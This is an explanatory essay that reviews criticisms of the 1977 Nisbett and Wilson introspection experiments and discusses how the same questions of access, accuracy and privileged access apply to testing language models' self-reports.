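# Criticisms of human introspection experiments and what they imply for testing AI self-reports

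## What introspection is and what the experiments try to establish

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states and processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives the example of a person who discovers she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror, which few philosophers would call introspection. Most philosophers agree that introspection must at least produce judgments about a mind rather than the outside world, work only for one's own mind, and concern what is happening there now or happened a moment ago. They disagree about other conditions, including whether introspection must be direct and whether it must detect a state that already existed.

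Sensations are the easy case. In *Introspection and Evidence*, the philosopher Byrne observes that whatever method he uses to find out that he has an itch, it does not work on anyone else's itch. To learn that someone else has an itch, he has to watch their behavior, see the insect bite, or be told.

It is harder to tell whether people know their reasons by introspection. A man might say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have observed this cause in his own mind, or he may have inferred it as an acquaintance could, by thinking about why people enjoy parties and picking a likely cause. He could give the same explanation either way. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about which method people use, and researchers now ask the same question about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which also explain their own behavior fluently when asked.

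### The three conclusions of 1977

The party example comes from two psychologists at the University of Michigan. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier research and added small experiments of their own, most of which changed some detail of a situation and then asked people whether it had affected them. They drew three conclusions:

1. People often cannot report accurately how particular stimuli affected their judgments and choices. Sometimes they do not know that the stimulus was there, or that they responded, or that any inference took place.
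2. When people do report such effects, they may not be consulting a memory of the process. They may be applying a causal theory, which is a general belief about what sort of thing causes what sort of response.
3. Some reports are correct, but even these do not come from introspection. They are correct because the causal theory happens to fit the case.

In this account, people's causal theories come from several sources. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says he stopped because the light was changing. Others come from patterns people have noticed in themselves, such as a golfer's bad mood after a bad round. When people have no rule or pattern to apply, they can still judge whether the stimulus resembles the response closely enough to be a plausible cause. Nisbett and Wilson did not think most of these theories are false. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will dislike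 the stranger and correctly say why, because the blow is hard to miss and an obvious cause of dislike. People make errors when the real cause is easy to overlook or seems implausible, or when a plausible cause is present but has no effect.

The three conclusions need different kinds of evidence. To show that reports are wrong, an experimenter needs only an independent measure of what influenced the person. To show that reports come from causal theories, the experimenter needs some evidence of their source. Nisbett and Wilson relied on the finding that outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same answers as the people who had been in it. The conclusion about correct reports is the hardest to support, since working introspection would also produce correct reports, yet they stated it with the least qualification. Their summary is more cautious, proposing only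 that there "may be little or no direct introspective access" to higher mental processes. They also conceded that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. Testing that, they wrote, would require interrupting a process while it was running or coaching people in introspection beforehand. Their data showed that whatever access people have was too weak to produce accurate answers to questions asked seconds or minutes later.

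Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that a person knows what she is attending to and what she currently senses, and that she knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. But they denied that she has access to the processes that produce these things, and they thought that people easily confuse those processes with their results. An acquaintance of theirs, asked how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name, said that he knew exactly how: he had thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. His report was true, but it described an intermediate result and didn't explain how his uncle's name came to mind.

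Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, described Nisbett and Wilson's paper as perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but knew of no experimental program continuing its work.

### Access, accuracy and privileged access

Much of the dispute is about three properties that the party-goer's answer can have or lack. If he enjoyed the party because of the company, his report is accurate, meaning that it would match an independent measure of the influence he describes. Its accuracy doesn't show how he arrived at it. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, thought of the other guests, and quickly checked that his six worst enemies had not been there. If so, he got the right answer without introspective access to the process, which would be a way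 of knowing about it that doesn't rely on inference from evidence others could use too.

He can also have access and still give a wrong report. He may have noticed during the evening that the wine was cheering him up, but say "the people" because that is the more polite answer or because he has forgotten by the time someone asks.

Privileged access is judged by comparing the man with an observer. The man is called the actor, since his judgment is under study, and an observer is anyone who tries to explain his evening from outside. The actor may well do better than a stranger, if only because he knows who his enemies are, but he would lose that advantage if the stranger had a list of them. The actor has privileged access only if he still does better than a matched observer, who has all the outside evidence he has.

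Philosophers often use "privileged access" more loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, the phrase can mean that self-knowledge is especially secure, or that people acquire it by a method that works only for their own mental states. A person could have such a method without having especially secure self-knowledge. If the method were so error-prone that a shrewd observer could guess his states just as accurately, he would have introspective access but no measurable advantage from it.

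### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. The text a user supplies is the prompt. The context window contains the prompt and the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and in an ordinary chat it is the model's only record of the conversation. To compute the probabilities, the model passes long lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. These numbers are called activations, and they differ with every text. A second set of numbers, the weights, controls the arithmetic. Developers set the weights by training the model on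 a very large body of text, and can adjust them later by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. A prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

A statement that a model makes about itself can therefore have more than one source. It may repeat something from training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, but the model produces it because developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. The model may also draw on its earlier replies in the context window, which anyone else could read. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that a model given a different model's conversation history would carry on as if the words had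 been its own. A statement looks much like human introspection only if it depends on the model's activations by some route other than the written text.

### Three definitions for models

Comșa and Shanahan require less than that. Under their "lightweight" definition, a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They chose this definition because it avoids the contested idea that a mind is directly present to itself, and because it fits theories on which people understand themselves with the same tools they use to understand others.

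The definition still excludes many self-reports. When they asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, the model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. It was most likely imitating the way human writers describe their work, with no causal link between the account and how it had produced the poem. By contrast, they accept a report in which a model writes a sentence and correctly judges from the style whether its sampling temperature is high or low. The causal link is clear here because the temperature affects the style, and the style affects the judgment.

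*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the lightweight definition of introspection is too broad. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. The lightweight definition counts this as introspection because the report is accurate and the fever caused it, by way of the thermometer. Almost nobody would call it introspection, since anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer and reached the same conclusion.

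Song and colleagues define introspection as a process that gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than "any process with equal or lower computational cost available to a third party". The sleeper fails this test, and so does a model that infers its temperature setting from its own prose, because another reader of that prose could do the same. When Song and colleagues compared models on this task, they found no advantage for a model judging itself.

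The definition takes computation into account because a researcher who has a copy of a model can, with enough computing, recover anything the model computes. A definition that required knowledge no one else could obtain would therefore rule out every model. Under this definition, a model could qualify by using little computation to report what an outsider could learn only through a computationally intensive analysis of its activations. The process does not have to be perfectly reliable, only more reliable than other methods that use as little computation.

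Song and colleagues' test is a stricter version of one that Nisbett and Wilson proposed in 1977. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to credit people with awareness of an influence only when their reports were more accurate than those of observers who had only a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues require a model's report to outperform any process that takes no more effort. No experiment can try every such process, so a model that beats one particular observer has passed only part of the test. Still, the test seems right for someone who wants to use self-reports, because a model's report adds nothing if an outside evaluator could produce the same information with the same effort.

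Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires privileged access, but they argue that privileged access is not enough. A language model does everything by computing on its activations. Even when it labels a film review as positive, it is reading out an internal state, and nobody takes this as a sign that it introspects. They therefore also require that the state producing a report represent something about another state, for instance that an answer was a guess.

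Their analogy comes from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. They want to exclude simple alarms, such as a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow beyond a certain size. Such a rule might be right nearly every time, but it would resemble the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature without representing it as anything.

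This definition is very hard to test. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct criterion for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest some evidence that would help. A state that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should also use that state elsewhere, for example to hedge an answer. Finally, researchers should be able to distinguish the state from whatever cue usually triggers it, such as the size of the activations in the alarm example.

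Researchers also differ over what a model's introspection would be about. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines it as hidden reasoning over the model's own policy, meaning how the model tends to respond to inputs, and reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies. Lindsey prefers to reserve "introspection" for access to present internal states and to use "self-modeling" for knowledge of the form "given this question, I would answer that way". Similarly, philosophers generally deny that people can introspect their character traits the way they introspect their feelings.

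*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, describes the results on privileged access in models as mixed. Some of the disagreement is about data, but a result can also meet one definition of introspection and fail another. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a form of concept injection, in which an experimenter adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and asks whether the model notices. The text stayed the same, and the models located the change far more often than chance. Zou and colleagues count this as introspection even if the models detect nothing more specific than an anomaly, as long as the report depends on the change through an internal route and does not merely translate it into words. For Singh and colleagues, the same success would leave their question open, because an anomaly detector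 could do all of this without representing the model's own processing.

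## Experiments that planted a cause and asked people about it

In most of the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper, the experimenter planted a cause by changing one detail of a situation for some participants but not others. If the two groups behaved differently on average, the detail had an effect, whatever the participants said about it.

### Cords, bystanders and pills

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. He asked people to tie the cords together, but they were too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. After each solution he asked for a different one. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most people never discovered it on their own. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually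 set a cord moving. They then typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and only after persistent questioning. Even their answers are doubtful, because people also credited a decoy. Maier sometimes twirled a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless, and everyone who saw this before the real hint said that the decoy had helped and the real hint had not. Nisbett and Wilson took this as a sign that people were choosing whichever hint looked more like the solution. They also admitted that Maier had used only one type of problem, and that the spatial reasoning it required may be especially hard to put into words. Some people may also have noticed the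 hint and forgotten it by the time he asked.

In many experiments, published together in 1970, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in trouble when more witnesses are present. In one, participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. The experimenters asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the other witnesses had influenced them, and they always denied it. But they had a strong motive to deny it, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. Few people would want to say they ignored a seizure because others were around to deal with it.

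Two experiments with dummy pills don't have this problem. In 1966 Nisbett and Stanley Schachter told some participants that a pill would give them palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are also common reactions to electric shocks. The experimenters expected these participants to blame the pill for the symptoms and so put up with stronger shocks. These participants accepted four times as much current as a comparison group. When asked why, one gave the typical answer that he had perhaps got used to electricity by building radios as a boy. Only 3 of the 12 said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. When the experimenters explained their theory, participants typically found it interesting and thought it probably applied to many people, but not to them.

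In the second experiment, from 1970, Michael Storms and Nisbett gave dummy pills to insomniacs. Those who expected the pill to make them more alert reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, presumably because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying. Those who expected it to relax them reported taking 42% longer. Both groups attributed the change to exams, roommates or girlfriends, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pills after taking them.

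The experimenters' theory of how the pills worked could be wrong, in which case participants were right to reject it. Nisbett and Wilson replied that something about the pills or the instructions must have caused the difference between the groups, whatever the mechanism, and that participants mentioned neither.

### Word pairs and the awareness ratio

Nisbett and Wilson chose more ordinary judgments for their own studies. They made sure that participants had noticed the planted detail, and they mostly used verbal material so that nobody would fail to mention the detail just because they lacked the words for it.

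In one study, 81 male psychology students memorized pairs of words and then did a word association task. Some pairs were meant to cue particular answers. Students who had memorized "ocean-moon", for example, were expected to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, and on average they doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

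To find out whether this third knew something, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ (cued students who gave the target word − uncued students who gave it)

The denominator of the ratio is an estimate of how many students the cue influenced. Suppose 100 students memorize "ocean-moon" and 100 do not, and that 20 of the first group and 10 of the second say "Tide". About 10 of the first group would probably have said it anyway, so the cue influenced about 10 people. If 4 students report an influence, the ratio is 40%. If 15 do, the ratio is 150%, because some of them would have said "Tide" without the cue.

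The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, far more students reported one than the cue had probably affected. The 244% probably came from one of the weaker cues. In the example, the ratio cannot exceed 200% even if all 20 students who said "Tide" credit the cue. If only students who gave the target word counted as reporting an influence, the ratio could reach 244% only if the uncued group gave the word at least 59% as often as the cued group.

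The ratio is a rough measure. With 81 students and targets this rare, the estimated number of people influenced by a given cue must have been small, so a few answers could change the ratio a great deal. The ratio also compares totals, so even a ratio of 100% would not show that students knew what had influenced them. If ten students were influenced and ten reported an influence, they might not be the same ten. Still, ratios this scattered are hard to explain if students could reliably tell when a cue had worked.

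Many of the reasons the students volunteered may have been true. A student who had never heard of Tide could not have named it, whatever word pairs he had memorized, so its fame was a real cause of his answer. Nisbett and Wilson conceded the general point. The planted factors that worked in their studies made a response two to four times as common. Such a factor may be necessary for the response without being enough to produce it, and participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. This is a good defense of a student who says that Tide is well known, but a weaker defense of one who denies, when asked directly, that the word pair played any part. Even that student is right if he would have said "Tide" anyway.

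### Stockings, nightgowns and an unpleasant teacher

The best-known of the 1977 studies grew out of a failed attempt to vary the smell of garments in shops, during which Nisbett and Wilson noticed that the position of the garments seemed to matter. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 378 passersby to compare four different nightgowns and 52 to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and to say which was the best quality and why. Shoppers chose the rightmost item disproportionately often, and with the stockings they preferred it to the leftmost by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned position. When the interviewer suggested it, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried glance.

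The worried glance is a problem for the study because it could be a sign of embarrassment. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a shopper who suspected that position had swayed her might well deny it to avoid looking foolish. The same embarrassment could also have kept her from mentioning position before the interviewer asked about it.

It is also unclear whether position was the cause. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, suggest that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right, following a rule of preferring the next pair if it was as good as the last. The rightmost pair would then win because shoppers saw it last. A shopper using this rule could truthfully deny that position as such had influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves wondered whether people were in the habit of shopping around before choosing.

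But nobody reported such a rule either. A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks argues that the setup is at fault, because identical stockings give a shopper no good reason to prefer one pair, so any difference in quality that she cites will be wrong. Judging introspection from this case would be like judging color vision in dim light. This seems a serious objection to the stockings study. It is weaker against the nightgown study, because the nightgowns differed and shoppers could have had real reasons for their choices, yet they still chose the rightmost one too often.

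*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues more generally that sceptics have confused a decision with its psychological causes, and that introspection is about the decision-making process itself. On this view, a shopper might know perfectly well what she went through in choosing without knowing what caused the process to go as it did.

The confusion of cause and effect is clearer in a study where students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his students. They then rated how much they liked him and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while a majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

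Both groups denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that these students had reversed cause and effect. This is convincing for appearance and accent, which were practically the same in both versions, but less so for mannerisms, since a man acting like a strict disciplinarian may well move and gesture differently.

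### Influences that people reported and nobody could find

In three more studies, people made the opposite error. In the largest, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. Neither passage detectably changed how moving students found the scene, and average ratings differed by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had mattered, and most of them said it had increased the impact.

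Nearly everyone said that the crib passage had affected them in the same direction, so the reports can't be defended by arguing that it moved some readers, put off others, and the effects cancelled out in the average. If these people were right and the passage had raised each of their ratings by even half a point, the average should have gone up by about 0.4. Chance differences between the groups might have hidden an effect of that size, but the simpler explanation is that the passage had little effect.

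In the second study, 90 students watched a documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. A power saw ran in the hall outside for some of them, and the projector was out of focus for others. Neither detectably changed their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who had heard the saw said that it had lowered at least one rating. In the third, 75 male students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some read an assurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The assurance had no effect on the predictions, but most of the students who read it said that it had affected their prediction, usually by raising it.

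These questions may have prompted the mistakes. A student who is shown a vivid passage and then asked how it affected him can easily assume that it was meant to affect him. In the film study, the experimenter apologized for the bad viewing conditions before asking about them. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that such perceived demands might have contributed to the mistakes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, went further, concluding that the 1977 data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that suggest which answer the experimenter wants.

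Demand can't be the whole explanation, however. The students who saw the blurred film got the same apology and the same question, and only 27% of them said the focus had lowered a rating. Nisbett and Wilson called this result their only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy. Perhaps a noisy saw seems a more likely cause of a bad experience than a blurred picture, which would fit their theory.

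The results of another study, by Nisbett, Eugene Borgida and Amos Tversky, are harder to explain by a tendency to say yes or no. They asked 60 students to guess how people would behave on average in three experiments, after telling some of them how one randomly chosen person had behaved. This information strongly affected the guesses for some experiments and had no effect for others, but students reported relying on it moderately every time. A general bias in their answers might explain why they reported too much or too little reliance, but not why their reports didn't vary with the information's actual effect.

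### How much the choice of situations matters

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they had picked these situations largely because they expected participants to be wrong. They added that they had picked poorly, since most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect had one. Their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

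This is only partly reassuring. It shows the influences were hard to guess, even for two specialists, so anyone relying on causal theories was likely to get them wrong. But it doesn't show that the situations were typical, since Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are often right about obvious causes. The almost complete failure they observed therefore applies only to influences that are hard to guess, and it can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life.

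Comparing group averages creates another difficulty. Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, writes about later experiments on unconscious influence, but the argument applies here too. Suppose people judge words as good or bad, and a hidden cue makes them slightly faster. A careful experiment can detect this because its design filters out everything else that affects people's answers. Each person may still have judged the word for reasons they knew. Someone who doesn't mention the cue may lack insight, or the cue may have mattered too little to be worth mentioning, since nobody could list every influence on a choice.

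An effect may also be concentrated in a few people. A commenter on Yvain's *the limits of introspection*, a blog post about the 1977 paper, suggested that the pill in the shock experiment might have affected only the 3 participants out of 12 who credited it, in which case everybody's report was correct. This seems unlikely, because if the other nine had accepted no more current than the comparison group, the three would have had to accept about thirteen times as much as that group to bring the average up to four times. But without figures for each participant, nobody can tell how many the pill influenced, and therefore how many were wrong. The commenter also found that the original 1966 article did not include the interviews, which Nisbett and Wilson took from unpublished data.

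### Can one person see what only a comparison reveals?

Most of these studies used a between-subjects design, in which each participant met only one version of the planted factor. A student saw either the warm teacher or the cold one. MacCoun's thesis reviewing the dispute, *In Search of Introspection* (1983), cites several critics who thought this unfair, because the experimenters could learn what the teacher's manner did only by comparing the two groups, yet they expected each student to know it after seeing one version. Nihm's *Self-reports on mental processes* (1984) turned the complaint into an ironic recipe for proving that people lack self-insight: the researcher uses a between-subjects design with some deception, asks people to identify the manipulation, and, when they fail, concludes that they don't understand their own behavior.

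Nisbett and Lee Ross had answered the critics in 1980. In a within-subjects design, where each person meets several versions, participants can watch their own responses change along with the factor. If they then name the factor correctly, they may have worked it out from their behavior, as an onlooker could, rather than by introspection. Nisbett and Ross also argued that "life itself has a between design", so between-subjects experiments are closer to ordinary experience. People know a warm instructor or a cold one, but never two who differ only in warmth.

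MacCoun replied that this standard is too strict. No experiment varies one thing while holding everything else constant, any more than everyday life does, and psychologists routinely accept within-subjects designs as long as they allow for effects that carry over from one trial to the next. People can also make rough comparisons in everyday life. Most students, for example, have had both warm and cold teachers and could notice how they reacted to each.

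Nisbett and Ross are right that if people often have to explain a choice after meeting only one version of the situation, their poor performance in these experiments is a warning about such explanations. Someone with direct access to the causes of her own judgment would not need to compare versions to identify them, which answers the complaint that even the experimenter could not identify the cause from one participant. The experimenter needs the comparison because he can only observe her judgment from outside.

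A student can know that the teacher's coldness made his accent irritating only if she knows that she would have liked the accent if he had been friendly. She could remember every thought and feeling she had during the interview and still not know this, because she never saw the friendly version. So the between-subjects studies are fair tests of whether people can tell what difference a factor made, but much poorer tests of whether people know what went through their minds.

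Later experimenters did let people see the factors vary. In an experiment that MacCoun describes, Peter White (1980) had participants rate how much they liked 32 fictitious people, each presented through four pieces of information, and say how much each piece had affected them. White could then compare each person's reports with that person's ratings. Participants who reported immediately after each judgment were more accurate about three of the traits than participants who reported a week later. This advantage disappeared when White analyzed the data across participants, as Nisbett and his colleagues had done, which shows that an analysis of averages can miss knowledge that individuals have.

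Weiss and Brown got a less favorable result, even though they too measured influences separately for each person. Women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences on it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end they said how much each factor had influenced their mood, and their answers differed widely from the weights the researchers calculated from the diaries. MacCoun found no obvious explanation for the conflict with White's result. One difference is that White's more accurate participants answered right after each judgment, while the women had to sum up two months in which many things had varied at once.

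## Why a wrong report does not show a lack of access

The women who kept mood diaries had two months to forget what had affected their moods. One of them may have known on a rainy day that the rain was getting her down, but forgotten it by the time a researcher asked. Her answer would then be wrong because of her memory rather than a lack of access. Participants in the 1977 studies usually answered within minutes or seconds, but even then a lack of access was only one of several things that could have made their answers wrong.

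### From a state to a report

A correct introspective report takes six steps:

1. The state or influence occurs.
2. The person gets information about it by introspection.
3. She remembers this information until someone asks.
4. She understands the question as being about it.
5. She finds words for it.
6. She is willing to say them.

Only a failure at the second step is a lack of access, but a failure at any later step can also make the report wrong. If the state never occurred, the person may be correctly denying a state that the experimenter mistakenly expected.

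Experimenters often have only a theory as their reason to believe that a state occurred. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 experiment in which Valins and Ray showed pictures of snakes to people who feared them, while playing what they said was the person's own heartbeat. The beat sped up before electric shocks but never for a snake. Afterwards, these participants went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless. Valins and Ray proposed that the participants had decided they were not so afraid of snakes after all. But when asked directly how frightened they were, the participants gave no sign of having decided this.

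The same mismatch appeared in most of the similar studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Behavior changed as the theory predicted, but people's reports did not. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people could not report what had changed. It is also possible that the fear never changed and something else brought people closer to the snake, in which case their reports were correct. According to MacCoun, the psychologist Daryl Bem argued more radically that attitudes may not exist until someone asks about them.

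In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, and those who believed they had a free choice about it moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Nisbett and Wilson took this to mean that people had changed their minds without experiencing any change. A comparison group recalled their earlier opinions accurately, but this doesn't rule out bad memory, because their opinions hadn't changed and they could have got the answer right by assuming so. The experiment shows that people forgot their old opinions, but leaves open whether they noticed the shift while they were writing.

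The question can also mislead. Nisbett and Wilson observed that a question about an object draws attention to the object and away from its surroundings. A shopper asked why she chose a nightgown will think about the nightgown, and may not mention moving along the table even if she noticed doing so. MacCoun reports that several critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had not always asked the exact questions their analyses assumed.

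People sometimes lack the words to report what they know. The title of the 1977 paper reverses the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", as when a skilled person cannot describe what she is doing. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that this happens. They expected people explaining why they liked someone to leave out posture, gaze and tone of voice, partly because there are few words for such things.

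A long dispute about learning shows how hard it can be to find out what people know but haven't said. In experiments dating back to the 1950s, participants said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "uh huh" or "good" after, say, every plural noun. Participants then produced more plural nouns. The first researchers reported that people were unaware of the influence. Later researchers questioned participants at greater length and found that everyone who had learned could name the connection between their words and the experimenter's murmurs. Either the early questioning was too brief to bring out what people knew, or the later questioning gave them the idea.

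A 1969 variation supports a real lack of awareness, at least in some conditions. Rosenfeld and Baer told the participant that he was the experimenter, while the supposed subject, who was working for them, rewarded him for a particular response. He didn't notice the connection between the response and the reward, even under extensive questioning. If long questioning were enough to suggest the connection to people, it should have done so here too.

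People may also give wrong reports because they never try to remember. Nisbett and Wilson thought it likely that people who are asked for their reasons do not search their memories, and turn first to stock explanations from their culture. They offered this as part of their case against introspection, but it weakens the case, because a wrong answer from someone who did not try to remember is little evidence of what she could have remembered.

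### Accuracy with and without access

People can have access and still give a wrong report. A participant who spots the pattern in the plural-noun experiment might deny having noticed it because he thinks noticing has spoiled the study.

People can also give a correct report without access. Nisbett and Wilson discuss research in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists said how heavily they had relied on different pieces of information, and researchers compared their answers with weights calculated from their actual judgments. Almost every study found some match, though it was far from perfect. Nisbett and Wilson did not take this as evidence of access, because these professionals learn formal rules about what should count. A broker could probably have stated his weights before seeing any stocks, which would not be introspection.

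The stocking study includes a report with neither access nor accuracy. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson recalls that one shopper did say that position had probably influenced her. She was taking three psychology courses and had just learned about order effects. But she had chosen the second pair from the left, which only 17% of shoppers preferred, while 40% preferred the pair on the far right. She seems to have applied a theory from her lectures to a choice that it didn't fit. An experimenter who took any mention of position as self-knowledge would have credited her with it, even though her choice showed little sign of the effect.

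Clear cases in which people have access and also report accurately are harder to find, because a right answer may always be a good guess. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* provides the best candidates. In its five studies, people made choices and then described how they had made them. Many described the process very accurately and did better than informed observers.

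Reading a report closely doesn't seem to reveal where it came from. Johansson and colleagues asked 80 people to choose the more attractive of two faces. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 27.5% of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made. The researchers compared 163 of these explanations with 228 explanations of real choices and found very few differences in wording, emotion, certainty or complexity, none of which remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The same methods picked up more than twenty differences between the explanations that men and women gave, so they were not simply too crude.

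The result shows that a fluent and sincere explanation is poor evidence of access, but not that people also make up their explanations of real choices. People were looking at a face and saying what was attractive about it whether or not they had chosen it, so their explanations might well sound alike even if some people remembered why they had made their real choices.

### How much one wrong report proves

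A wrong report is still some evidence of a lack of access, and a made-up example shows how much. Suppose that 100 people have access to an influence on their judgment and another 100 do not. Without access, people have to guess, and 80% of them get it wrong. With access, 60% still get it wrong, because they forget, misunderstand the question or keep quiet. That makes 140 wrong reports, 80 of them from people without access. So if someone from this group gives a wrong report, the probability that she lacks access rises from 50% to about 57%:

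(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

A correct report is more informative. Of the 60 people who answer correctly, only 20 lack access, so the probability that a person lacks access falls from 50% to 33%.

Nisbett and Wilson chose influences that were hard to guess, which increases this imbalance. If everyone without access got the answer wrong, there would be 160 wrong reports, 100 of them from people without access. A wrong report would then raise the probability of no access to only 62.5%, but a single right report would prove access. Such experiments are therefore good at revealing access if people have it and can report it, but much worse at showing that people lack it.

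Repeated wrong answers would be stronger evidence of a lack of access. If one person answered eleven unrelated questions wrongly, and she had access either in all eleven cases or in none, the probability of no access would rise from 50% to about 96%. But this assumes that each error is independent of the others, and errors within one experiment usually aren't. If fear of looking foolish kept one shopper from mentioning position, it probably kept many of the others from mentioning it too, so the 52 shoppers' answers would not count as 52 separate tests.

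The result depends mostly on how often people with access would answer wrongly. If they answered wrongly only 10% of the time, a single wrong report would raise the probability of no access to 89%. The 1977 studies did not measure this rate. An experimenter could estimate it by asking about something people surely can introspect, such as what they were paying attention to, after the same delay and with the same risk of embarrassment. If people answered those questions well but still got the influences wrong, memory or embarrassment would be a much less plausible explanation.

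Nisbett and Wilson had one argument that does not depend on reports. They wrote that if people knew position was affecting their choices, they would try to correct for it, and the effect would disappear. This assumes that anyone who notices an influence wants to resist it and can. A bystander may realize he is hanging back because other people are there, and hang back anyway. People who know two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still see one as longer.

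### Could any result have refuted the 1977 thesis?

A second objection, from Smith and Miller (1978) in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, was that no result could count against the claim that people have no access. Nisbett and Wilson took wrong reports as evidence against access, but attributed correct ones to causal theories that happened to fit. Smith and Miller warned that a cause might be judged "plausible" partly because people had reported it correctly, which would make the explanation circular.

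They also suspected that Nisbett had a motive for arguing that people lack access, because he was a leading researcher in attribution theory, which is about how people explain their own and others' behavior. In experiments like those on snakes and insomnia, participants behaved as if they had explained their feelings in a new way but reported no such explanation, which was a problem for the theory. If people can't report these processes, the missing reports don't count against it. According to MacCoun, Cotton warned in 1980 that researchers who accept this reasoning may ignore what participants say whenever it contradicts the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is wrong.

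Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts accurate reports when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Part of the charge can be answered because an experimenter can judge plausibility by asking other people beforehand, without relying on whether the report was right. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the prediction by having women judge a job applicant. The women reported almost perfectly accurately what had influenced their judgments of her intelligence, as the researchers expected, since people share clear ideas about what shows intelligence. Their reports of what had influenced how much they liked her, and of what had influenced two other judgments, were practically worthless.

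The experiment could have turned out differently, so the claim about accuracy is testable. The claim about access is less testable, because a person with weak introspection would also be most likely to detect obvious and plausible causes. Nisbett and Wilson made another prediction that separates the two accounts better. They expected people to be more confident in a plausible cause that had no effect than in an implausible one that did. Someone with good access to her own reasons should be more confident in the cause that had an effect.

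### Process and content

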